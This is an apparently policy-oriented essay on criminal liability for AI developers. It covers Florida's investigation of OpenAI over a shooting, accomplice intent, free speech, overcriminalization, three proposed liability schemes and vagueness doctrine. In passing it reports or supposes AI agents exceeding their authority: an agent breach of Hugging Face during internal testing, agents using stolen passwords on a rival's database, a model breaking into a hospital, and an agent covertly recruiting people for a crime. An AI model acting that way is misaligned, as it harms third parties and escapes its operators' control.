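Uthmeier widened the investigation to cover the murder of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose suspected killer had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. On 1 June he filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors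 off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). By the end of September he had not charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

On 8 September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier called for a new criminal offence covering companies whose AI products take part in crimes. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes liability for any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, focusing on those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and a suspension of business in Florida. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, noted that nobody had drafted the bill yet. Legislators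 can't consider one before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

It is unclear whether this is a politicised prosecution. Uthmeier was running for election that November, and an investigation announced at a press conference helps a candidate whether or not it leads to charges. But two people had died and the chat logs are disturbing, so a prosecutor with no election ahead might well have opened the same investigation. Party loyalty explains little, since Uthmeier took the side that his party's president opposed. Caputo reports that Florida's governor wanted to restrain AI, while the state House, on orders from the White House, refused even to schedule a hearing on his bill.

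### The intent that an accomplice needs

Uthmeier's summary of the law on accomplices omits the part that is hard to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, prosecutors must also prove that the helper had a conscious intent that the crime be done, and did or said something meant to bring it about. This mental state is purpose, the most demanding one in criminal law. An OpenAI employee who was careless about violent users would fall well short of it, as would one who knew that a few such users must exist.

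The comparison with a human being is therefore weaker than it sounds. A gun-shop clerk who explains a safety catch isn't guilty of murder if the customer then shoots somebody. If the clerk had heard questions all morning about a shooting at the local university, he should have called the police, and a jury might be suspicious if he didn't, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he wanted people to die.

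Since ChatGPT can't supply that intent, prosecutors need a guilty employee. That probably explains the request for organisation charts and staff lists.

The Supreme Court took a narrow view of a related question in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting the group's material. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their services and failing to remove them. The case doesn't bind a Florida criminal court, since it was a civil suit under a federal statute. A chatbot also writes its own answer to a particular user, while a social network mostly carries what other people write. Even so, a murder conviction should require at least as much culpability as an award of damages.

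Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, are more open to a prosecution. They think OpenAI could be criminally liable if it knew that criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Consciously ignoring a clear risk is recklessness, which isn't enough to make someone an accomplice to murder in Florida. It might support a charge of manslaughter, which covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", but prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths despite the gunman's own decision to shoot.

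Ramsden and Loring's example of such evidence comes from New Mexico, where a jury found Meta civilly liable after hearing that it had received repeated warnings about specific harms to children and kept the design choices responsible for them. Uthmeier's own example, mentioned in Straight Arrow News' *Florida suspects ChatGPT had a hand in the deadly FSU shooting*, was Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2020 and admitted that it had kept marketing to specific doctors it had good reason to suspect of misusing its drugs. To match that evidence, Florida would need something like an internal message flagging Ikner's account and proof that a manager read it and did nothing.

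The September proposal could remove this obstacle. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office didn't specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. Uthmeier did ask aloud how aware executives had been, so the eventual bill may include a fault requirement. Without one, a company could be guilty whenever its chatbot gave a criminal some useful help, however good its safeguards were. The proposal also covers any company that "distributes" an AI product, so app stores and sites that host other people's models, such as Hugging Face, could be criminally liable too.

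This is close to the pattern Stuntz described. The new crime would give prosecutors a good deal more leverage, because Uthmeier could then threaten to suspend a company's business in the third most populous state.

### Neutral answers and false alarms

*Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Brown, 2026), a widely shared article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, defended OpenAI in response to a civil suit by Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims. It didn't discuss Uthmeier's investigation, but its arguments are about whether OpenAI did anything wrong at all, so they apply to criminal charges as well.

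Brown argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that many harmless people ask. Students want to know when the student union is crowded, hunters ask about safety catches, and academics research mass shootings. Ikner could have found the same information with an ordinary search. Brown also doubts that the chatbot could have connected Ikner's questions, since he may have asked them in separate conversations.

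The timing weakens the point about public information. According to Caputo, the most alarming questions came within about two hours one morning, and the first of them named the university. A system with access to the whole sequence had much more information than a search engine that answers one query at a time. Whether ChatGPT had that access depends on how the conversations were stored and linked, which an investigation could establish. The point is still a good answer to the claim that OpenAI caused the shooting, but a weaker answer to the claim that it should have noticed.

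Brown's best argument is that companies liable for missing a killer would report anyone who asked about guns, mental health or historical violence, and would overwhelm the police with useless tips. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would identify 90 planners but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 false alarms for every real one.

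Human reviewers could cut that figure considerably before anyone called the police, and a company might decide to report only the most specific threats. But criminal liability would encourage it to report more, because a missed attack could lead to prosecution, while a mistaken report would have almost no consequences for the company but might bring armed officers to a stranger's door. Civil liability creates the same incentive, though the threat of conviction makes it stronger.

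### Free speech

Civil-liberties groups object to criminal AI laws on free-speech grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends rights online, represented the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein in a 1990s case in which a federal court held that computer source code is speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues that the First Amendment protects what people create and learn with AI. Both groups worry that a company that could be punished for its chatbot's answers will block lawful ones to be safe.

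The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about bookshops. In *Smith v. California* (1959) it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a cautious bookseller would then stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many legal ones. A strict liability offence for chatbots would have the same defect on a much larger scale, because a company can't read every answer in advance.

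Speech that deliberately helps a criminal gets much less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a published manual on how to commit murder. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to assist murderers. The result depended on the publisher's intent, and accomplice liability depends on intent too. Prosecutors would probably have no accomplice case against OpenAI unless they could prove that it intended to help Ikner, and if they could prove that, the First Amendment would probably not protect the company.

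Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Ramsden and Loring note that courts have been wary of duties that would force companies to monitor users pervasively or suppress lawful but troubling speech, so the free-speech objection may survive in some form whatever judges decide about chatbot output. The objection also bears on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and minors.

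The free-speech objection has little force in a case like the breach of Hugging Face. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers isn't expressing anything, and a law against recklessly releasing such an agent would punish conduct. The objection is strongest against laws like Uthmeier's, which concern what a chatbot tells people, and against restrictions on publishing a model's code. It is much weaker against most of the duties that frontier safety laws impose, such as testing and security.

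### General laws or AI laws

Libertarian think tanks such as Cato and R Street object to AI-specific rules as such. Adam Thierer of R Street calls the alternative "permissionless innovation", in which people may build new technologies without asking first and answer under ordinary law for the harm they do. This position is compatible with criminal punishment, since someone who uses AI to commit fraud has still committed fraud. Andreessen Horowitz made the same point about SB 1047, noting that federal law already criminalises biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

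*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is the fullest academic version of this objection. Dickinson argues that legislators tend to panic about new technologies and pass laws that are soon out of date, while older, general rules on negligence, contracts and crime adapt well. In Dickinson's view, legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to regulate it wisely, and the large companies they rely on for advice will shape the rules to suit themselves.

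Dickinson's concern about enforcement is the closest to overcriminalization. Officials may choose whom to pursue based on politics, career ambitions or a desire for publicity, and they have more discretion when the technology is new and the facts are uncertain. Dickinson cites accusations that the tax authorities singled out conservative groups under President Obama, and criticism that federal investigations of elite universities under President Trump were political. Dickinson acknowledges in a note that the tax example is contested, because later reporting found that officials had also scrutinised groups on the left.

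The main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Congress passed it in 1986, mainly with government computers in mind, and made it a crime to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended the law to essentially every computer connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, prosecutors could argue that employees committed a federal crime when they broke their employer's rules on computer use, for example by checking social media.

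Courts disagreed for years about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who misuse information they are entitled to access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate in an official database for private reasons. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused the information. The majority noted that the government's reading could make criminals of people who embellish a dating profile.

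The hacking law is a good warning for anyone drafting an AI offence. Phrases such as "unsafe deployment" or "loss of control" could come to cover ordinary conduct as AI agents spread, just as "authorized access" did, and the courts took 25 years to limit the hacking law after Congress extended it. But the problem seems to have been the law's breadth rather than its focus on one technology. Prosecutors stretched the idea of "honest services" in much the same way, even though fraud law is as general as any law in the federal code. A narrow AI law could therefore be safer than a broad general one.

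Florida poses a harder problem for Dickinson's remedy. Uthmeier opened his investigation without any AI statute, using a rule about accomplices that is old and general, as Dickinson prefers. The rule didn't stop Uthmeier, an ambitious official, from demanding a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. If it protects OpenAI in the end, that will be because it requires intent.

### Which objections apply to civil law too

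Critics often present these arguments together, but only some of them are reasons to prefer civil penalties to criminal ones.

| Objection | Criminal penalties | Civil penalties sought by the state | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest forecast could lead to prison | Yes | No | No |
| The company lacked an accomplice's intent | Yes | No, where negligence is enough | No, where negligence is enough |
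| Companies will block lawful answers | Yes | Yes, but less strongly | Yes, but less strongly |
| Companies will report innocent users to the police | Yes | Yes, but less strongly | Yes, but less strongly |
| Officials will choose targets for bad reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-specific rules age badly and favour large firms | Only if written for AI | Only if written for AI | Only if written for AI |

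Only the objections about prison and intent are specific to criminal law, and careful drafting can largely meet both. A legislature could punish lies about test results but not forecasts, or require proof that somebody at the company knew of the danger. The worry about officials, however, applies to anything a government enforces. Both of Dickinson's political examples, the tax authorities and the Department of Education, involve agencies using civil powers.

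In Florida, Uthmeier's criminal investigation had produced subpoenas and headlines by the end of September, but no charges. In the civil suit, where he doesn't have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, he requested a court order that would restrict OpenAI's development of new models. If a judge granted it, OpenAI could lose far more than it would from most criminal fines. Removing all criminal penalties from AI laws would spare executives the risk of prison under those laws, but an attorney general could still use a civil suit to do serious harm to a company he disliked.

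## The case that criminal penalties are worth the risk

Supporters of criminal penalties worry that if AI laws leave them out, a company could cause serious harm through carelessness and nobody would be guilty of a crime. Many also think American prosecutors are too lenient with large companies, rather than too harsh, as critics claim.

### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe published a proposal in August 2026, two days after OpenAI released its report on the Hugging Face breach. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe had led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which company officers can go to prison for up to 25 years if negligence causes a worker's death. The AI offence would apply to companies. Prosecutors would have to prove two elements:

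1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment.

The court would then convict unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

Prosecutors wouldn't have to show what any employee knew or intended. In the hospital example, they would have to prove that the developer's model broke into the network and that the damage passed the threshold. The developer would then have to explain what it did about the warning in its test report. It would have a stronger defence if it had spent a month fixing the fault, but the defence would probably fail if nobody had read the report.

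The second element fits the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI was still testing those agents internally. It also excludes websites that only host somebody else's model, while the Florida attorney general's proposal might cover them. The first element is less clearly defined. Slabe doesn't suggest a figure for the threshold, and the breach would fall outside the offence if the threshold were California's $1 billion in property damage. Slabe also describes the required link in two ways, once as harm the system "caused" and once as harm it "materially contributed to". The second wording could cover a chatbot that gave a gunman useful answers.

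The offence is modelled on section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. British law already punished companies that failed to prevent bribery or tax evasion by people acting for them, and section 199 added fraud. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

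Slabe's offence goes further than section 199, which requires a fraud by a dishonest person before the company's procedures matter. Slabe sees this as an advantage because prosecutors would never have to fit an AI system's behaviour to the definition of a human crime. The American precedents are also narrower than Slabe's offence. Slabe cites TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea for failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, but that crime requires the failure to be wilful.

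The reversed burden of proof is the most contentious part. Slabe argues that it is justified because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer's precautions were inadequate. In an ordinary prosecution for negligence, the jury would have to acquit, because 60 per cent is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under Slabe's offence it would have to convict, because the developer has shown only a 40 per cent chance that it was careful. On the question of fault, a conviction would be slightly easier to win than a civil negligence claim, in which the claimant has to prove carelessness.

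American courts might accept this. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. But the state had already proved an intentional killing. In Slabe's offence, only the company's precautions separate a criminal from a careful developer with bad luck, so it matters a great deal whether developers can know in advance which precautions count as reasonable.

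Slabe considered but rejected dropping the defence altogether. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express, and would discourage useful work. Slabe argues that society loses little if strict rules deter some transport of nuclear waste, but that AI has a far wider range of benefits. Strict liability would remain available for missed reporting deadlines and skipped audits, and perhaps for civil damages.

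Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave. A critic could object that a crime that seldom leads to a verdict has to work mainly through the threat of a charge. Britain's experience is also a little discouraging. Skansen Interiors was the first company to put a similar defence to a jury, in a 2018 bribery case, and the jury convicted it. It was a small London refurbishment firm that had reported the bribes itself and had stopped trading by the time of the trial.

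### Treating the AI system as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis would change what counts as a company's conduct without changing the list of crimes. The law holds companies responsible for their employees' conduct partly because companies are in the best position to discipline and correct them. *Algorithms Acting Badly* argues that the same reasoning applies to the software companies use. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be responsible for what the algorithm does as if an employee had done it.

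That covers the forbidden act but not the guilty mind. To avoid any talk of robot minds, Diamantis (2019) would have courts compare a company's AI agents with employees. Suppose the agents log in to a rival's database 200 times in a year with stolen passwords. If employees had done this, a court would infer that the company knew, so it should infer the same when agents do it. *The Extended Corporate Mind* supplies a philosophical basis, the thesis that a mind includes whatever sufficiently assists its thinking, such as a calculator. On that view, a company's mind can include its algorithms. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to go further, with formal measures that auditors and courts could use to determine what a company knows through its AI systems.

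Diamantis makes a good argument that treating staff and software equally under criminal law would remove an incentive to automate. At present, a company can reduce its exposure to criminal law by replacing staff with software, because software can't have a guilty mind.

Slabe objects that a pattern of conduct may be hard to prove. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach suggests how complex and expensive such work can be. A single catastrophic break-in might show no pattern. Diamantis's rule also gives a company no credit for its safeguards, since the ordinary American rule on employees doesn't either.

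Diamantis's proposal creates no new offences, but it could expose developers to prosecution more widely than Slabe's would. Slabe's offence applies only when harm passes a threshold. Under Diamantis's proposal, anything an agent did could count towards any crime a company can commit, from hacking to false statements. This seems fair for a firm that has replaced 50 clerks with 50 agents, but a developer that runs thousands of agents at once would give a hostile prosecutor many more acts to search through.

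### Strict liability for the largest harms

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further than Slabe would. Both are fellows of the ERA research programme, but Krook starts from a different crime. An AI agent hires people through freelance websites to carry out parts of a plan, such as renting a van or collecting a package, and none of them knows that the plan is illegal. The law can't attribute criminal intent to the agent, the people it hires may have none, and the developer didn't foresee any of it.

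Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired helper would each be liable in five scenarios, mainly under British law. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the person knew or intended or whether they were negligent, and nine are no. The count makes the gap in liability look bigger than it is, because several of the nine are for the agent itself, which no court can punish anyway, and when one party escapes liability, another may still be guilty.

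Krook suggests strict liability offences for developers, limited to "systemic risks", meaning harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures rather than to individual users. Developers would be in a similar position to chemical manufacturers, who can be guilty of polluting a river even if they were not careless. Such laws encourage vigilance, and Krook argues that harm on this scale is serious enough to count as a wrong against the state.

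Krook has doubts about the idea. Researchers have worked for more than twenty years to make AI systems resist manipulation, and users can still use prompts to get past models' safeguards, so a strict rule might punish developers for failing at something nobody knows how to do. At one point Krook also describes the liability as based on a failure to put proper safeguards in place. That is a form of negligence, which brings the proposal much closer to Slabe's.

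The three proposals would treat the same developer quite differently. The table covers a case in which a model breaks into a hospital, the harm is large enough to meet Slabe's threshold and Krook's definition, and no employee had a guilty mind.

| Proposal | Careful developer, one break-in | Careful developer, repeated break-ins | Careless developer, one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe | Not guilty if it can prove its precautions | Not guilty if it can prove its precautions, which would be harder | Guilty |
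| Diamantis | Probably not guilty, as there is no pattern | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty, as there is no pattern |
| Krook | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Only Slabe's offence consistently separates careful developers from careless ones, as a criminal law should if a conviction is to mean anything. Krook mentions another way to distinguish them, which is to infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, as Australian courts have begun to do. A developer that released agents with hardly any testing might then count as reckless even if no individual was. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness, so this approach is safer for defendants than reversing the burden of proof.

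### The case that companies escape too often

Scholars of corporate crime argued for tougher enforcement long before anyone proposed AI offences. The American Prospect (2015) reviewed two of their books, opening with the complaint that had led House Democrats and Republicans to set up a task force on overcriminalization in 2013.

*Why Not Jail?*, by the law professor Rena Steinzor, draws on five case studies of lethal corporate crime and urges prosecutors to use existing laws more inventively against middle and senior managers, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. In *Why I Wrote This Book*, Steinzor contrasts the treatment of executives with eight million marijuana arrests in the decade from 2001, 88 per cent of them for simple possession. She thinks this contrast has a devastating effect on the rule of law.

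The prosecution of Don Blankenship shows what these scholars have in mind. Blankenship ran Massey Energy, the coal company that owned the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. *The Boom and Bust of American Imprisonment* recounts that the trial lasted 24 days and the jury deliberated for nine days. The jurors rejected charges that could have brought up to 31 years in prison and convicted Blankenship only of conspiring to violate mine safety rules. He received a year in prison, less than subordinates who had pleaded guilty and cooperated. Supporters of tougher enforcement regard the case as far too lenient, but Blankenship still published a booklet from prison calling himself a political prisoner.

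The second book, Brandon Garrett's *Too Big to Jail*, is about companies. Large firms accused of crimes usually negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement or something similar. According to the New York Review of Books, which calls the book the definitive study of these agreements, Garrett found that many companies committed further crimes after setting up the compliance programmes they had promised. Shareholders bear the cost of the fines, though most of them did nothing wrong.

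John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, has called the problem a crisis of underenforcement, and blames much of it on prosecutors' limited resources. A large company can spend more on a single case than prosecutors can, and prosecutors often rely on investigations by the company's own lawyers. Samuel Buell's view supports the case for criminal penalties less strongly. He agrees that executives are hard to convict, but thinks the main reason is that business crime takes place inside ordinary business, where even a determined prosecutor has difficulty proving what a manager knew and intended.

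If Buell is right, a low number of convictions doesn't by itself show leniency. Nobody knows how many corporate crimes occur, so nobody can say what share prosecutors pursue. Steinzor's case studies have the same weakness as Silverglate's stories of abusive prosecutions, because both authors chose cases for being outrageous. A better test would take a law that makes almost everything criminal and look at whom prosecutors charged.

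### How prosecutors use a very broad law

Federal environmental law comes close to providing that test. Congress made nearly any violation of the main pollution statutes a potential crime, including failing to keep a document for the required time. Most of the felonies require only that defendants acted knowingly. If broad laws lead to unfair prosecutions, these statutes should have produced many of them.

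In *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime*, Uhlmann (2014) examined 864 defendants in 664 cases, all charged in federal court from 2005 to 2010 after investigations by the Environmental Protection Agency. Over three years, 120 law students at the University of Michigan read indictments, plea agreements and judgments, looking for four aggravating factors that Uhlmann thought could justify a criminal charge. At least three students reviewed each defendant's records, and supervisors settled disagreements.

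| Aggravating factor | What the students looked for | Defendants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive violations | Violations lasting more than one day | 679 | 79% |
| Deceptive or misleading conduct | Lying or concealment during the offence, in official records or in a cover-up | 545 | 63% |
| Operating outside the regulatory system | Making no effort to comply, for example by never getting a permit | 287 | 33% |
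| Significant harm | Deaths, serious injuries, evacuations, dead animals, costly clean-ups, or a charge of endangering people | 144 | 17% |
| At least one of the four | | 828 | 96% |

Only 36 defendants had none of the factors, and 638 had two or more. Adding the years up to 2014 raised the share with at least one factor to 98 per cent.

The definition of repetition is broad, since an offence that continued into a second day counted. Uhlmann had wanted to count only companies that kept breaking the law after regulators intervened, but court documents rarely recorded that. Leaving repetition out lowers the figure to 88 per cent, or 761 defendants, so the result doesn't depend on it.

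The figures on negligence are more relevant to AI. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to pollute through ordinary carelessness, and prosecutors charged 129 defendants with this over six years. Uhlmann judged that only 12 of them had been charged purely for negligence, with no deception, serious harm or knowing violation. Seven of the 12 appeared to have made a careless mistake on a single day, including a company whose pump failed and let brine into a wildlife refuge. Seven defendants in six years is a small number, though each could reasonably question why the case was criminal.

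Ozymy and Jarrell (2020), in *EPA's Criminal Prosecution and Punishment of Environmental Crimes*, reviewed the EPA's case summaries from 1983 to 2019 and found 2,571 prosecutions with 4,402 defendants, including 1,089 companies. In 951 cases, prosecutors also brought charges outside environmental law, such as fraud or obstruction. The summaries mentioned somebody hurt or killed in only 93 cases. Ozymy and Jarrell thought many of the defendants were wilful or repeat offenders, but that some cases, such as those over pesticides that killed migratory birds, were arguably too marginal for criminal prosecution.

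These studies are good evidence against the claim that prosecutors pursue honest businesses over paperwork, but much weaker evidence that they choose fairly among the guilty. Decisions not to charge are secret, so Uhlmann could not compare the offenders who were charged with those who were not. If 1,000 companies falsified their pollution records and a prosecutor charged only the 100 whose owners supported the other party, Uhlmann would still find deception in every case and have no way to detect the bias.

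The evidence also comes from the prosecution's side. The students relied largely on documents written by prosecutors, who have good reason to mention a defendant's lies. Uhlmann had headed the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section for seven years, approving its charging decisions. He drew the four factors partly from the government's own guidance, so it isn't very surprising that prosecutors followed them.

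Later figures show that the measure reveals little about whom the government has decided not to prosecute. Uhlmann's *New Environmental Crimes Project Data Shows That Pollution Prosecutions Plummeted* found that most defendants in the first two years of the Trump administration still had at least one aggravating factor, so the measure barely moved. But the number of defendants fell by 61 per cent, from 191 in 2011 to 106 in 2014, 90 in 2017 and 75 in 2018, according to Deccan Herald's *Criminal prosecutions for pollution drop under Trump*.

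Uhlmann told E&E News, in *Trump DOJ slow-walks environmental enforcement*, that only a deliberate retreat by the administration could explain a 70 per cent drop in water-pollution prosecutions. He may be right about water, but the larger fall for pollution crime as a whole came earlier, under President Obama, when the number of defendants dropped by 45 per cent in three years as budgets tightened. Whatever the cause, companies that broke the law in 2018 were much safer from prosecution than companies that did the same in 2011, although Congress had not rewritten the statutes.

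This history is probably an imperfect guide to AI offences. Environmental prosecutors have had decades to learn which violations deserve a charge, and in the early years they fought over it so bitterly that Congress held three investigations into possible political interference. Enforcement of an AI offence would start at that early stage. There would also be far fewer potential defendants, so a pattern of unfair decisions about whom to charge might never show up in the statistics.

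### Who gains from a stronger intent requirement

Critics of overcriminalization usually want Congress to adopt a default rule requiring proof of a guilty mind whenever a criminal statute doesn't mention one. Malcolm argues for this reform in *Morally Innocent, Legally Guilty* because too few federal laws have adequate intent standards. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Congress Needs to Make Up Its Mind* presents it as a way to curb abuse of prosecutorial discretion.

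Many progressives suspect that mens rea reform mainly protects businesses. Crimes without a clear intent requirement are common in food, pollution and workplace regulation, where the defendant is often a company or a manager. A default intent requirement would make those cases harder to prove and do little for someone accused of robbery, which already requires intent.

In *Mens Rea Reform and its Discontents*, Levin (2019) treats this opposition as a symptom of what is wrong with American criminal justice and traces it to three bad habits: relying on criminal law to solve social problems, responding to inequality by treating privileged defendants as badly as poor ones, and withholding mercy from people one dislikes. Steinzor's comparison with marijuana arrests is open to the second criticism. The gap between executives and drug users is an argument for equal treatment, which a government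 could also achieve by arresting fewer drug users. In *Decarceration and Default Mens Rea*, Levin adds that opponents of mass incarceration should welcome a rule that favours defendants over the state.

Reformers also dispute who would benefit from reform. Serota, in *On Guilty Minds*, contends that it would mostly be poor people, underserved people and people of colour, as with other improvements to criminal justice. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people charged with having a gun while belonging to a banned group, such as felons or immigrants without legal status, can be convicted only if they knew they belonged to it. The decision gives Serota's claim some support, since few of the people charged with that crime run companies.

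Serota's answer is good for criminal law in general but doesn't help much with AI, because nobody poor will be charged with deploying a frontier model. If only developers can commit an offence, a stronger intent requirement would protect only developers. Levin's objection still applies, because it concerns how the state should treat any defendant, including a rich and unpopular one.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. As Uhlmann notes, Coffee was among the critics who complained in 1991 that environmental statutes were weakening the requirement of a guilty mind. Someone can consistently want the law to require more proof of fault and want prosecutors to bring more cases against executives who are clearly at fault.

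### Whether large companies are easy to pressure

Both sides accept that prosecutors have wide discretion and that most corporate cases end in a negotiated deal, but they disagree about who has more power in the negotiation. UPS, for example, paid $40 million to settle the pharmacy case. A critic of prosecutorial leverage would say the company paid to avoid an indictment, while a reader of Garrett might say it was rich enough to buy its way out of a trial.

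Blankenship and FedEx support the second reading, since both could afford to fight and did much better than the original charges suggested. So does earlier research by Jeremy Firestone, which Uhlmann describes. Firestone found that the EPA seemed more likely to pursue criminal enforcement against small companies than against Fortune 500 firms. That should worry anyone drafting an AI offence, because a start-up with thirty employees would be an easier target than OpenAI. Section 199 applies only to large organisations, but Slabe's two elements contain no such limit.

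An indictment can hurt even a wealthy company by driving customers away before any verdict, and a large company has more customers to lose.

The earlier invented example, in which an indictment costs a developer $400 million in lost business and a conviction adds a $100 million fine, shows how both readings can be true at once. If prosecutors have a strong case, with a 90 per cent chance of conviction, the most the developer should pay to settle is

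$400 million + (0.90 × $100 million) = $490 million.

With a very weak case and a 5 per cent chance of conviction, it should still pay up to

$400 million + (0.05 × $100 million) = $405 million.

A developer that is almost certainly guilty would pay only about a fifth more than one that is probably innocent. If the first developer's agents had done $2 billion of damage, Garrett's readers could fairly call its settlement lenient, and the second developer could fairly call its own settlement extortion.

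The result depends almost entirely on the $400 million in lost business. If customers ignored the indictment, the two figures would fall to $90 million and $5 million, and the developer facing the weak case could safely refuse to settle. The dispute therefore depends on how much business a frontier developer would lose from a criminal charge alone. The nearest comparisons, Arthur Andersen and FedEx, suggest opposite answers.

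## Whether AI safety offences can be written clearly enough

A threat to prosecute a company is most useful to prosecutors when nobody can tell in advance whether the company is guilty. Critics of criminal AI laws expect this uncertainty to be common, because lawmakers struggle to define an unsafe AI system. Supporters can answer that criminal law has always relied on words such as "reckless" and "reasonable". American judges have argued about such words for more than a century.

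### When a criminal law is too vague

Courts derive the void-for-vagueness rule from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Under this rule, a criminal law is invalid if it fails to give fair notice, meaning that ordinary people can't understand what it forbids. It is also invalid if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they are deciding for themselves whom to punish.

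In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that did not give fair notice of what it prohibited, because people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess at its meaning. The law made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Employers paid a range of wages, and nobody could say which was the current rate or how far the locality extended. A cautious contractor would have had to pay the highest wage in the surrounding area, although the legislature had not required this.

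*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people who wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification if the police asked. In less than two years, officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who often walked through white neighbourhoods, about 15 times. Prosecutors charged him twice and won one conviction. The Court struck down this law too, because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. The Court called the lack of guidance for officials a more important defect than the lack of notice.

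AI companies would probably rely most on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for people caught with a gun after three violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". After four earlier cases on whether crimes such as drunk driving and fleeing from the police in a car qualified, the Supreme Court declared the clause void for vagueness. Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, it struck down a similar clause about "substantial risk" that the government was using to deport a convicted burglar. Deportation is a civil matter, but the majority thought it severe enough to apply the standard used for crimes. A company facing a court order to dissolve might argue that dissolution is severe enough too.

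*Johnson* and *Dimaya* don't show that a crime of releasing a "seriously risky" model would be unconstitutional. The clauses in those cases required judges to estimate the danger of an imagined, ordinary version of a crime such as burglary, rather than of what the defendant had actually done. The majority in *Johnson* said it did not doubt the constitutionality of the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a case about one released model would involve real conduct.

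### Crimes that depend on a matter of degree

The Supreme Court has accepted quite loose wording when a jury can apply it to facts. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives who sold turpentine and rosin argued that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, was too vague to be a criminal statute. Two years earlier, the Court had interpreted the Act as banning only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, so guilt depended on how far a business went. Justice Holmes rejected this argument, writing that people often have to estimate a matter of degree correctly and may go to prison if a jury later disagrees. The executives won their appeal on other grounds.

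The vagueness rule protects businesses less than individuals. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a village ordinance that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that companies can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where penalties are civil, and less where a law might deter speech. It said a requirement of intent can make loose wording more acceptable.

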